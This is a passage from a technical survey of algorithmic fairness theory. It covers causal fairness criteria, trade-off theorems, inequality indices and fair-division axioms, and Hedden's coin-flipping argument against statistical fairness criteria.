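If features can take infinitely many values, the space of populations has infinitely many dimensions, and no measure on it behaves like ordinary volume. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore use a substitute called *prevalence*. Roughly, a set of exceptions is negligible if it has zero volume within every parallel copy of some suitable finite-dimensional slice. In the proof, moving between populations within a slice shifts some people across an admission threshold, which removes the coincidence needed to satisfy the criterion.

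Exceptions with zero volume can still exist, and some are natural. If two groups have exactly the same distribution of features and outcomes, a single threshold gives them equal admission rates in every category. Anyone who accepts the "we're all equal" axiom thinks the groups' true qualities have nearly the same distribution.

The theorem also does not show how much a dominated policy loses. If the groups are nearly identical, a policy that meets the criterion exactly may be worse than the alternative by only a few graduates. A college that accepted small differences in admission rates might lose nothing. The theorem further assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously. When many applicants have exactly the same value, more policies can be undominated.

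### The admissions example

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants for a college that can admit half of them. A third belong to the target group, whose members have had fewer educational opportunities on average. This makes them less prepared and lowers their test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score.

For each criterion, the researchers found the best policy that met it when λ was 1/4. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more members of the target group. Someone who cares about both therefore has a reason to reject the policy that meets the criterion, however they weigh the two.

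Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, because it required the college to choose all its students by lottery. The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. The criterion requires their chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been if they had belonged to the other group. Suppose they might then have had any test score. The average can equal the highest chance only if everyone included in it has that chance, so every member of the other group must have it. The criterion also requires each remaining applicant's chance to equal an average over that same group, so they have the same chance too. This shared chance can be at most 50%, because the college has places for half of the applicants.

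In this example, path-specific fairness leads to the same lottery even if it blocks only the path from race through educational opportunities to test scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could base admissions on age but still not on test scores.

The lottery result requires race to affect different people's scores by different amounts. If the test at the invented college from the previous section lowered every group B member's score by ten points, cutoffs of 85 and 75 would satisfy the criterion, because changing an applicant's group would change the score and the cutoff by the same amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues reasonably think such uniform effects are rare.

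*Counterfactual predictive parity* is a less demanding causal criterion. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. A college with two thresholds can sometimes meet this condition without being dominated. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it cannot if the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in each group follow a certain family of bell-like curves.

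### Judging policies by their consequences

Nilforoshan and colleagues propose that institutions drop these constraints and choose the policy with the best expected outcomes. A college that values diversity can give it a weight in the utility function, such as λ. The college would still need causal reasoning to estimate how admission would affect each applicant. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate such effects and to find out people's preferences.

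This approach can produce different thresholds on predicted success for different groups, whereas the 2017 paper supports a single one. If λ is 1/4, a college that applies one threshold to u(x) will require a chance of graduating that is 25 percentage points lower from target-group members than from others, for example 35% instead of 60%. The two papers use the same method, but the second allows unequal thresholds because it gives diversity a value of its own. In the United States, the legal argument for a single threshold now counts against the college's policy, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

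A defender of counterfactual fairness could reply that nobody's chance of admission should depend on their race, whatever the consequences. The theorem doesn't cover this view, because it defines a policy's value as the sum of the values of the applicants admitted, regardless of how the college chose them. Proving that a policy is worse by the standards of everyone who judges by results will therefore not persuade this defender.

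The lottery result is harder for that person to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any assumption about utility. In cases like the example, removing every effect of race from admissions requires ignoring test scores completely, which most people who find counterfactual fairness attractive probably did not have in mind.

### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) presents three theorems about the drawbacks of equal treatment. Each divides a population into a group b and everyone else, and measures disparity by a ratio ε, the average harm that a rule causes outside group b divided by the average harm it causes within it. The harm can be of any kind, such as a wrong prediction. When ε is 1, the averages are equal.

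The first theorem applies when even the best possible rule makes some errors in group b. Let m be the lowest average loss that any rule can achieve in group b. If ε is 1 or less, the average loss over the whole population is at least ε × m. If ε is greater than 1, the lower bound is ε × m multiplied by the share of people outside group b.

If ε is at most 1, the average cost within group b is at least as high as the average outside it. The overall average is therefore at least the average outside group b, which is ε times the average within group b, and so at least ε × m.

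For example, suppose group b is 20% of the population, and the lowest achievable error rates are 20% in group b and 5% elsewhere. The best rule is wrong about 8% of people overall. Equalizing the error rates requires raising the lower one to at least 20%, by making mistakes about people whom the rule could have judged correctly. The overall error rate would then be at least 20%.

Than's conclusion that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" does not follow from the theorem. If the lowest achievable error rate is 10% in both groups, the best rule already has equal error rates, so requiring fairness does not make decisions worse. A trade-off requires the further assumption that one group is harder to predict than the other, which is often true but is not part of the theorem.

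Than also applies the framework to statistical parity by treating each flag as a cost. But a rule that flags nobody then has no cost, which violates the theorem's assumption that some cost is unavoidable. False negatives raise the same problem, because a rule can avoid all of them by flagging everyone. The theorem therefore applies to overall error rates and similar costs, but not to most of the criteria in the dispute over COMPAS.

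The second theorem concerns learning from a limited sample. It assumes that outcomes are yes-or-no and that a perfect rule exists, and it applies to the worst possible population for any given learning method. The proof divides the people outside group b into at least twice as many segments as there are people in the sample, and assigns each segment an outcome at random. The sample misses at least half of the segments, and a learner can only guess the outcomes of those it misses, so the expected error rate outside group b is at least 25%.

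From this, Than derives a lower bound of 1/4 on the expected ratio ε, with an adjustment to avoid dividing by very small numbers. However, the bound does not rule out equal error rates, which correspond to a ratio of 1. For example, a learner that flips a coin for everyone would have an error rate of 50% both inside and outside group b. The argument does establish that no learner can be accurate for every possible population, which is close to older results known as no-free-lunch theorems.

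Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. But the proof doesn't require the learner to be fair, and for any sample size it constructs a population on which the learner's expected error rate outside group b is at least 25%. It therefore can't show how much more data fairness would require.

The third theorem repeats the first for a limited class of models. For example, a hospital might diagnose a disease by flagging everyone whose blood test is above some cutoff, even though the disease raises the result in men and lowers it in women. No cutoff would work well for women, however much data the hospital had. The proof uses the same algebra and leaves out the same assumption, that the other group is easier to predict. In this case the hospital can equalize error rates with less harm to its decisions by using a better model.

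### Measuring accuracy against ideal data

All of these losses depend on what counts as an accurate decision. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that institutions should not measure accuracy against biased data. They attribute the trade-off to data that distinguish qualified from unqualified people less clearly in a disadvantaged group.

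In their example, scores on an exam follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The average scores are:

| | Unqualified | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 0 | 4 |
| Disadvantaged group | 1 | 4 |

The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. (The paper prints 1.5 for the disadvantaged group, but its formula gives 2.5.) These cutoffs reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates at 2.3%, but the share of that group's unqualified people who are accepted rises from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

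Dutta and colleagues prove that in such cases there are always "ideal" distributions for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, they can get such distributions by changing the average score of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group to 0. The two groups then have the same distributions, so a cutoff of 2 is best for both and fairness doesn't reduce accuracy.

The theorem shows only that such distributions exist. It constructs them to suit the fair rule, without evidence that they describe anyone's real abilities, and Dutta and colleagues note that other ideal distributions may fit equally well. Anyone who concludes that the loss of accuracy is only apparent must believe that the real data are distorted in the way the construction requires. Dutta and colleagues also assume that recorded outcomes are correct, so their model covers biased exam scores but not biased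 judgments about who is qualified.

They also suggest collecting more information about the disadvantaged group. They prove that an additional feature makes the two kinds of people easier to distinguish if and only if it provides information about the outcome that the existing features do not. In their example, a second test lowers the fair rule's error rate for the disadvantaged group from 9.1% to about 7.3%.

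### Unstated value judgments

This suggestion is one of the two main examples in Cooper (2020), *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, which argues that researchers carefully state the mathematical assumptions of their proofs but leave the normative ones implicit. Cooper objects that Dutta and colleagues treat data collection as neutral, although it is often a form of surveillance, and American authorities have long monitored minorities. Collecting more data only about the disadvantaged group would also make that group bear the burden of correcting the unfairness. In Cooper's view, the policy could create a new unfairness that the proof does not measure, even if the mathematics is sound.

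Cooper recommends that researchers state their normative assumptions and test what happens when they change them, as they already do with mathematical assumptions. For instance, they could ask how much surveillance is tolerable for a given gain in fairness, and include the answer as a constraint. Cooper thinks collecting more data might be acceptable in healthcare but almost certainly not in mortgage lending.

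Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, extend the criticism to the idea of a trade-off itself. They object that people who speak of "the cost of fairness" demand a justification for fairness while taking the value of accuracy for granted. They also argue that equal rates are a poor definition of fairness when, as supporters of affirmative action believe, a group needs some remedy for past injustice.

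Cooper and Abrams's most important argument is that errors in recorded outcomes can make a fairer model look less accurate. If a bank wrongly recorded reliable Black borrowers as likely defaulters, a model that reproduces those records will count as accurate, while a fairer model that corrects the mistakes will appear to lose accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off reported in such research is between fairness and past unfairness.

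This is right when the records are badly wrong, but some trade-offs remain even if every outcome is recorded correctly, as in the example with error rates of 20% and 5%. Wrong records also make some fairness criteria unreliable, since false positive and false negative rates depend on the same outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the related argument that imposing the popular criteria will not generally solve problems with the data. Statistical parity is less affected by wrong records because it doesn't use outcomes.

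The charge of hiding normative assumptions fits some of this work better than the rest. Cooper and Abrams criticize Corbett-Davies and colleagues for using immediate utility, which leaves out the possibility that detention leads to later arrests. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose the word "immediate" to signal this limit, and they discuss biased arrest data and long-term effects in their conclusion. Nilforoshan and colleagues also state the preferences they assume in a numbered definition. Both groups state their assumptions openly, though a critic can fairly say that they do not justify them enough.

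Dutta and colleagues' paper contains much of an answer to the objection about surveillance. They are thinking of people who seek something from an institution, such as a job applicant who would welcome an interview or a patient who wants a doctor to investigate their pain. These people consent to give more information and may benefit from it. Cooper could respond that consent means less when someone needs the job or the loan and can't refuse.

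They also point out that an institution could collect the additional information from everyone. In their example, the most accurate cutoffs reject different shares of qualified people in the two groups, with a gap of 4.4 percentage points. The gap falls to 3.4 points if only the disadvantaged group takes the second test, and to 3.7 points if everyone takes it and it is equally informative about both groups. Testing everyone would achieve most of the reduction without burdening only one group, but it would require collecting more data overall.

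## Axioms borrowed from inequality measurement and fair division

Most of the criteria so far are tests that a rule either passes or fails. No realistic rule passes them all, so an institution usually has to choose between rules that each fail at least one, and pass-or-fail results don't show which failure is worse. Two groups of researchers have borrowed from economics to address this. One measures unfairness with the indices economists use for income inequality. The other tests error-rate balance against axioms from *fair division*, the study of how to share a limited supply of something.

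### Turning predictions into benefits

Till Speicher, Hoda Heidari and colleagues, who wrote *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure how unequally an algorithm's decisions benefit people. Suppose a bank approves or refuses loans. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let ŷ be 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. The applicant's benefit is

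b = ŷ − y + 1

An applicant who would have repaid but gets no loan has a benefit of 0, an applicant the bank judges correctly has a benefit of 1, and an applicant who gets a loan and defaults has a benefit of 2. The formula compares what people get with what they deserve, so a correct refusal counts the same as a correct approval.

Other ways of scoring benefits produce other fairness criteria. If every approval counts as 1 and every refusal as 0, equal average benefits for two groups are the same as statistical parity. If every correct decision counts as 1 and every mistake as 0, they are the same as equal accuracy.

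### The axioms and the index

An index I assigns a single number to the list of everyone's benefits, b = (b₁, …, bₙ), and a higher number means more unfairness. Speicher and colleagues want it to meet these fairness axioms:

- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who gets which benefit. I(b₁, …, bₙ) = I(b₍₁₎, …, b₍ₙ₎), where the right side lists the same benefits in ascending order.
- *Population invariance*: copying the whole population any number of times changes nothing. I(b, b, …, b) = I(b).
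- *Transfer principle*: as in the first section, a transfer from a better-off person j to a worse-off person i lowers the index. I(…, bᵢ + δ, …, bⱼ − δ, …) < I(b) whenever 0 < δ < (bⱼ − bᵢ)/2.
- *Zero normalization*: the index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. I(c, c, …, c) = 0.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number changes nothing. I(cb) = I(b).
- *Subgroup decomposability*: for any division of the population into groups, I(b) = I_between(b) + I_within(b). The between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the index for each group.

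The Gini coefficient, probably the best-known measure of income inequality, fails subgroup decomposability. The *generalized entropy* indices meet all six axioms. If μ is the average benefit and α is any number except 0 and 1, the index is

E(b) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

Speicher and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks as showing that generalized entropy indices are the only differentiable indices with population and scale invariance. This omits decomposability, which *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) includes in its full list of Shorrocks's axioms. Without it the claim is false, because the square of a generalized entropy index meets all the other axioms but is not decomposable.

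The axioms do not determine α. A larger α makes the index more sensitive to differences among the people with the most benefit. The cases α = 1 (the Theil index) and α = 0 have separate formulas. The formula for α = 0 divides by each person's benefit, so it is undefined if the bank wrongly refuses even one applicant, whose benefit is then zero.

### A worked example

Four people apply for loans. The bank approves one who will default, is right about two, and refuses one who would have repaid. Their benefits are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 1. With α = 2, the exponent that Speicher and colleagues use in their experiments, the index is

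1/8 × [(4 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (0 − 1)] = 0.25

Now suppose the applicants with benefits of 2 and 1 belong to group A, and those with 1 and 0 to group B. The group averages are 1.5 and 0.5. Giving everyone their group's average produces the between-group part:

1/8 × [2 × (2.25 − 1) + 2 × (0.25 − 1)] = 0.125

Half of the unfairness is therefore between the groups and half is within them. The within-group index is about 0.056 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Each group's weight is its population share times (group average/overall average)^α, which is 1.125 for group A and 0.125 for group B, so each group contributes 0.0625 to the within-group half.

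If group A instead contained the applicants with benefits of 2 and 0, both groups would have an average benefit of 1 and the between-group part would be zero, even though both of the bank's mistakes would be in group A. With this benefit function, a wrongful approval cancels a wrongful refusal in the group's average, so a between-group part of zero does not guarantee error-rate balance.

Jin and colleagues define a stricter condition, *equal prediction*, under which the bank wrongly approves the same share of each group and wrongly refuses the same share of each group. This condition always makes the between-group part zero, and it is equivalent to error-rate balance when base rates are equal.

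### Why helping the groups can raise the total

Speicher and colleagues prove that a rule chosen to minimize between-group unfairness can have more unfairness overall. Among the rules that reach a required level of accuracy, let A be the one with the lowest total index, with any tie broken in favour of the smaller between-group part. Let B be the one with the smallest between-group part. If B's between-group part is smaller than A's, B's total must be higher, because otherwise B would have been chosen as A. Since the total is the sum of the two parts, B's within-group part must also be higher.

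For example, a bank has six applicants. Group A contains two who would default and one who would repay, and all three members of group B would repay. The bank is considering two rules:

| | Benefits in group A | Benefits in group B | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Approve group B and one defaulter from group A | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.167 |

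Both rules misclassify two people. Rejecting the only creditworthy member of group A equalizes the group averages but harms that applicant.

The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, since a choice that minimizes one part of a sum will often not minimize the sum. How much the total rises depends on the data. Speicher and colleagues tried a method that reduces the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data. As they tightened the constraint, unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily, but total unfairness rose over only part of the range.

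They also found that the between-group part was tiny. For one model of the COMPAS data, the total reached almost 0.6 at some cutoffs, while the part between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01. ProPublica's original counts give a similar result. If a low score is the favourable decision, the total is 0.184, and the difference between Black and white defendants accounts for 0.002 of it, or about 1%.

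A small between-group share is weak evidence that the racial disparity was trivial. Any weak predictor makes many mistakes about individuals, and these account for most of the total unfairness. The share also depends on how finely one divides people. Speicher and colleagues prove that splitting groups further, for instance by sex as well as race, can never reduce the between-group part. If every person were a separate group, all the unfairness would lie between groups.

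### What the benefit function assumes

Speicher and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded label is what each person deserves. For COMPAS, that means treating everyone without a new arrest as deserving a low score, so the earlier sections' doubts about arrest data apply here too.

The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are a further assumption. Jin and colleagues use the more general form b = a(ŷ − y) + c, in which a correct decision is worth c and a mistake adds or subtracts a. Neither the axioms nor the data determine these constants, yet they can decide which rule is fairer. Suppose one rule wrongly approves three of ten applicants and another wrongly refuses two of ten:

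| | Three wrongful approvals | Two wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 1 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| a = 1, c = 10 | 0.00099 | 0.00083 |

The rule with three wrongful approvals is fairer with the original benefits of 0, 1 and 2, but changing the benefits to 9, 10 and 11 makes the rule with two wrongful refusals fairer.

The original numbers strongly favour approving people. Suppose a bank can't distinguish between its applicants, of whom 20% would repay. Refusing everyone is right 80% of the time and gives an index of 0.125. Approving everyone is right only 20% of the time but gives an index of about 0.025, because most people then have the same undeserved benefit. Speicher and colleagues prove that when fewer than half of such applicants would repay, approving everyone is the fairest rule by this index. In their experiments with real data, unfairness kept rising as the models rejected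 more people, while accuracy rose and then fell.

Better information can also make the index worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and a bank that knows nothing else about them approves everyone. It then learns of a feature that picks out 180 applicants, of whom 89 would repay, and refuses those 180. Its mistakes fall from 100 to 98, but the index rises from 0.037 to 0.054. (These figures adapt an example in the paper, whose own numbers require a slightly negative number of wrongful approvals.)

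The axioms allow an index to count either benefits or harms, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two rules. In another of the paper's examples, group A contains 70% of the people with a negative outcome and group B contains 30%. One rule is wrong about 80% of these people in group A and 60% in group B, and a second rule reverses these rates. If a correct decision counts as a benefit of 1, the between-group index is 0.06 for the rule that is harder on group A and 0.04 for the rule that is harder on group B. If the index instead measures how unequally mistakes are distributed, the values are 0.008 and 0.010.

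Some of the axioms are also debatable as statements about fairness. Under anonymity, the total is the same whether a bank's wrongful refusals all fall on one race or are spread evenly, so anyone concerned about discrimination has to look at the between-group part. The index can also fall without anybody gaining. *IF-City* (2022), which applies the index to city planning, lists lowering the average benefit of better-off groups as one way to reduce inequality. If benefit is measured by approvals, a bank that approves 80% of one group and 40% of another could eliminate the between-group part by rejecting half the applicants it now accepts from the favoured group.

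The index still gives an institution that can defend its benefit numbers a consistent way to compare imperfect rules. Jin and colleagues show that the institution can also cap the index while training a model, and that with a large enough sample the measured value will probably be close to the true one. But much of the moral judgment lies in choosing the benefit numbers, and the axioms don't cover how to choose them. Jin and colleagues also mention a rival approach that derives fairness measures from axioms about social welfare.

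### Sharing a fixed number of places

In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia study the case where an institution has only k places to give. Each group has a calibrated score, and the allocation rule gives each applicant a probability of getting a place, with the probabilities adding up to k. Efficiency is the expected number of places that go to people with a positive outcome, such as students who will graduate. Error-rate balance requires the average probability of getting a place to be equal across groups among future graduates, and also among future dropouts.

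The researchers test this criterion against three axioms about how a rule should respond when circumstances change. In these axioms, aᵢ(N, k) is applicant i's chance of a place when the people in set N apply for k places, and M is the set of applicants who remain after some leave.

- *Resource monotonicity*: extra places make nobody worse off. If k′ > k, then aᵢ(N, k′) ≥ aᵢ(N, k).
- *Consistency*: if some applicants leave with whatever they received, the rule gives the others the same as before. If k′ is the sum of aᵢ(N, k) over M, then aᵢ(M, k′) = aᵢ(N, k) for everyone in M.
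- *Population monotonicity*: if some applicants leave and the number of places stays the same, nobody who remains is worse off. aᵢ(M, k) ≥ aᵢ(N, k) for everyone in M.

According to *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015), economists became interested in such axioms because of paradoxes in which someone could gain by throwing away some of their own goods. If error-rate balance is not required, a college can meet all three axioms by admitting the applicants with the highest scores. This is also the most efficient rule, so any loss of efficiency comes from combining the axioms with error-rate balance.

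**Resource monotonicity.** Suppose a college has applicants from two groups. Group A has one applicant who is certain to graduate, one who is certain to drop out and two with a 50% chance of graduating. Group B has four applicants, all with a 50% chance. The college can't distinguish between the members of group B, so that group's future graduates and future dropouts have the same average chance of a place. Error-rate balance then requires the same in group A.

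With four places, the college could give two to group B and two to the 50% applicants in group A. If it gets two more places, one for each group, it could admit the certain graduate and the certain dropout from group A and let the 50% applicants share the third place. Both allocations satisfy error-rate balance, but the extra places have cut the chance of admission for each 50% applicant in group A from 100% to 50%. The college can avoid this by still admitting both 50% applicants and splitting the new place between the other two members of the group. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always possible to avoid such a drop without losing more efficiency than error-rate balance already requires.

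**Consistency.** The other two axioms are much harder to meet. Here a college has four places and eight applicants:

| | Chance of graduating | Chance of a place | Chance after two people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, two applicants | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Group A, two applicants | 0% | 0% | (left) |
| Group B, one applicant | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Group B, three applicants | 0% | 33% | 67% |

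Error-rate balance holds with all eight applicants, because in each group the college expects one graduate, who gets a place, and three dropouts, whose average chance of a place is one in three. The two members of group A with no chance of a place then withdraw. The college can't tell the remaining two members of group A apart, so future graduates and future dropouts in that group must have the same chance. Error-rate balance then requires the same chance for both in group B. Each of the six remaining applicants gets a two-thirds chance. Three of them had a guaranteed place before the withdrawal and no longer do.

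Gölz and colleagues prove that the only rule satisfying both consistency and error-rate balance gives everyone the same chance of a place, k/n, whatever their scores. The proof adds two applicants with a 50% chance of success to each group and raises k to match. It then removes everyone else from one group, along with their places. The two who remain are indistinguishable, so their chance of a place must equal both the average chance for successes and the average chance for failures in the other groups. By consistency, the removal did not change those averages, so they were already equal before it. Similar removals show that every other applicant has the same chance of a place.

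**Population monotonicity.** The table also violates this axiom, since the college still has four places after the withdrawals. The remaining applicants can end up worse off even when someone who leaves gives up some chance of a place. If one of group B's certain dropouts also left, giving up a one-in-three chance, the five remaining applicants would each have an 80% chance, and group A's two would still be worse off than before.

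This axiom permits rules that depart slightly from equal chances. The researchers construct one that keeps every applicant's chance between k/(n + ½) and k/(n − ½). With 100 places for 1,000 applicants, each applicant's chance is between 9.995% and 10.005%.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that the loss of efficiency has no general limit. Suppose one group contains 100 applicants with a 99% chance of success and 200 with none, the other contains one certain success and 19,899 certain failures, and there are 200 places. The best rule with error-rate balance admits all 100 expected successes. If the 200 hopeless applicants leave the first group, error-rate balance forces the college to give all 20,000 who remain a 1% chance, so the expected successes get one place between them. Population monotonicity says that the departure can't have made them worse off, so they can't have had more than one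 place between them beforehand either. A rule that meets both conditions therefore achieves at most 1% of the efficiency that error-rate balance alone allows. (The published proof miscalculates the chance after the departure, but the theorem is correct.)

### The credit data and the reviewers' doubt

To measure how much the axioms reduce efficiency outside constructed examples, Gölz and colleagues used data on the credit scores of 174,047 people in four racial groups. About 70% of these people did not fall seriously behind on their debts. Gölz and colleagues compared several rules for giving out a fixed number of loans with the most efficient rule, which lends to the people with the best scores regardless of race.

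| Requirement | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Error-rate balance, with or without resource monotonicity | Less than 3.5% |
| Error-rate balance and consistency | Up to 30% |
| Error-rate balance and population monotonicity | Close to the loss under consistency |

The researchers did not know the best possible rule under population monotonicity, so they calculated an upper limit on its efficiency. That limit was only a few percentage points above the efficiency of giving everyone an equal chance. The 30% figure is this low because most people in the data repay. If only 10% of applicants would succeed, equal chances could lose up to 90%.

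In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning* (2019), Gölz and colleagues conclude that their results strengthen the case against error-rate balance. This conclusion assumes that a fair rule should meet the axioms, which one of the paper's three NeurIPS reviewers doubted. In the published review, this reviewer wrote that testing error-rate balance for consistency was "doomed to begin with", because the criterion is meant to respond to who is in the pool. The reviewer was more surprised that error-rate balance violates population monotonicity, but could not see why this should cause real concern. The other two reviewers were favourable.

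The objection to consistency is persuasive, because error-rate balance compares group averages, and removing people changes those averages. Population monotonicity is harder to dismiss. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a college that has to cut one student's financial aid because another student declined theirs. The college could avoid this by honouring its original offers, but error rates would then no longer be exactly balanced among the students who stay.

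Read in reverse, the table also shows that recruiting two hopeless applicants from group A raises the chances of the group's other two from 67% to 100%. A college could therefore favour a group by changing who applies, and still satisfy error-rate balance. This seems to be a weakness in the criterion even if one rejects population monotonicity as an axiom of fairness.

### Use outside research

No law, regulator or court is known to require either set of axioms, and no institution is known to make decisions about people with a classifier it designed to satisfy them.

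Several software tools calculate the inequality index. IBM's open-source toolkit AIF360 uses Speicher and colleagues' benefit formula and has a separate function for the between-group part. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* describes the same index in the financial company's own software library. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers it in SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models. AWS's *Generalized entropy (GE)* wrongly states that the index ranges from 0 to 0.5. If a bank wrongly refuses eight of ten applicants and is right about the other two, the index is 2. Clarify provides eleven bias measures for trained models, and AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* warns that they cannot all be satisfied at once and that the choice depends on the case. AWS's *Treatment Equality (TE)* adds that the tool is now closed to new customers. The fact that software includes a measure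 doesn't show that anyone bases decisions on it.

The nearest thing to an official use of an inequality index is in an Indian standard. In 2022 India's Department of Telecommunications consulted on a voluntary fairness assessment for AI systems (Digital Policy Alert), and its engineering centre later published a standard for rating them. In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) present a tool that applies the standard, and they list the Theil index among its measures. But when they tested the tool on the COMPAS data, they used only group measures such as statistical parity and differences in error rates. The scoring method comes from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), which also used group measures in its experiments.

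LinkedIn has used a different inequality measure, the Atkinson index. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes applying it to A/B tests, in which a company tries out a change on some of its users. Fortune (2020) reports that LinkedIn applies the index to quantities such as the number of job listings it recommends to a user. Used this way, the index measures how evenly a product serves people, not whether predictions about them are right.

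*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves that on platforms where people can open several accounts, no index satisfying the transfer principle can be immune to fake identities. One person who owns everything could appear as two accounts with equal shares, or as two accounts with 90% and 10%. The transfer principle requires the index to be higher for the uneven split, although the same person owns everything in both cases. The only immune measures depend solely on total wealth, so they can't detect inequality.

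*Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) notes that the Huntington-Hill method satisfies the monotonicity axioms of fair division but can violate a basic guarantee of proportionality. The United States uses this method to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The method works from census counts and makes no predictions about individuals, so it has no error rates to balance.

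## Hedden's coin-flipping argument against most statistical criteria

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that ten of them are not necessary for a fair prediction. The exception is calibration within groups. Hedden suggests that most of the conditions in the impossibility theorems were never requirements of fairness. Many readers of the theorems have assumed that they are, and have concluded that every realistic rule is unfair because none can meet all the conditions together.

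### Coins and rooms

Everyone in a population gets a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. Each person will toss their coin once, and the task is to predict who will get heads. The predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

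In Hedden's example, each room has 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room A then gets 9 heads from the coins labeled 0.75 and 1 from those labeled 0.125. Room B gets 6 heads from the coins labeled 0.6 and 4 from those labeled 0.4. So the base rate is 50% in both rooms.

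| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
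| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion requiring the same value in both rooms, so the predictor violates ten criteria. The values differ because room A has mostly clear cases, while everyone in room B has a coin close to fair. Unequal base rates can't be the reason. Error rates depend on how far people are from the cutoff, even when the cutoff is the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality.

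The predictor could match room B's error rates in room A only by making worse predictions there. It would have to predict tails for about 37% of the people with 0.75 coins and heads for 30% of those with 0.125 coins. This would raise the number of mistakes in room A from four to eight without preventing any in room B.

### The argument step by step

1. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
2. It violates each of the ten criteria in the table.
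3. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor violates it.
4. Therefore, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

Line 2 is arithmetic, and line 3 follows from the meaning of "necessary". Line 1 is a moral judgment about the case. Hedden supports it by pointing out that the predictor ignores which room people are in, that the label is clearly the right thing to look at, and that the room did not affect who got which coin. No other method could be expected to predict as well.

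If the coin predictor is perfectly fair, with no unfairness at all, then a critic would also be wrong to make the weaker claim that unequal error rates always make a predictor somewhat less fair, even if other considerations outweigh them.

In Hedden's sense, a predictor is unfair if it treats individuals unfairly because of their group. Someone who thinks groups themselves have a claim to equal error rates could reject line 1, but would then have to say that room B itself has been wronged, which is hard to believe.

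Another objection is that nothing in the example can be unfair because nothing depends on the predictions. Hedden answers that this concedes line 1, and that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, as when someone assumes that a Black guest at a club works there. One can also add prizes and penalties to the example. If everyone predicted to get heads had to pay a fine, a person in room B who then got tails could complain of bad luck, but hardly of discrimination against room B.

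The example is contrived. A random division of the forty coins into two rooms of twenty would produce this assignment about once in 138 billion tries. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a counterexample to a necessary condition only has to be possible, but it does affect what an auditor should infer from a large gap between real groups.

### Why calibration survives

A coin labeled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room, so the expected share of heads among people with that score is 60% in both, however the coins are distributed. The actual share can differ, since twelve coins labeled 0.75 produce exactly nine heads only about 26% of the time. Predictive parity fails because the people predicted to get heads have 0.75 coins in room A and 0.6 coins in room B.

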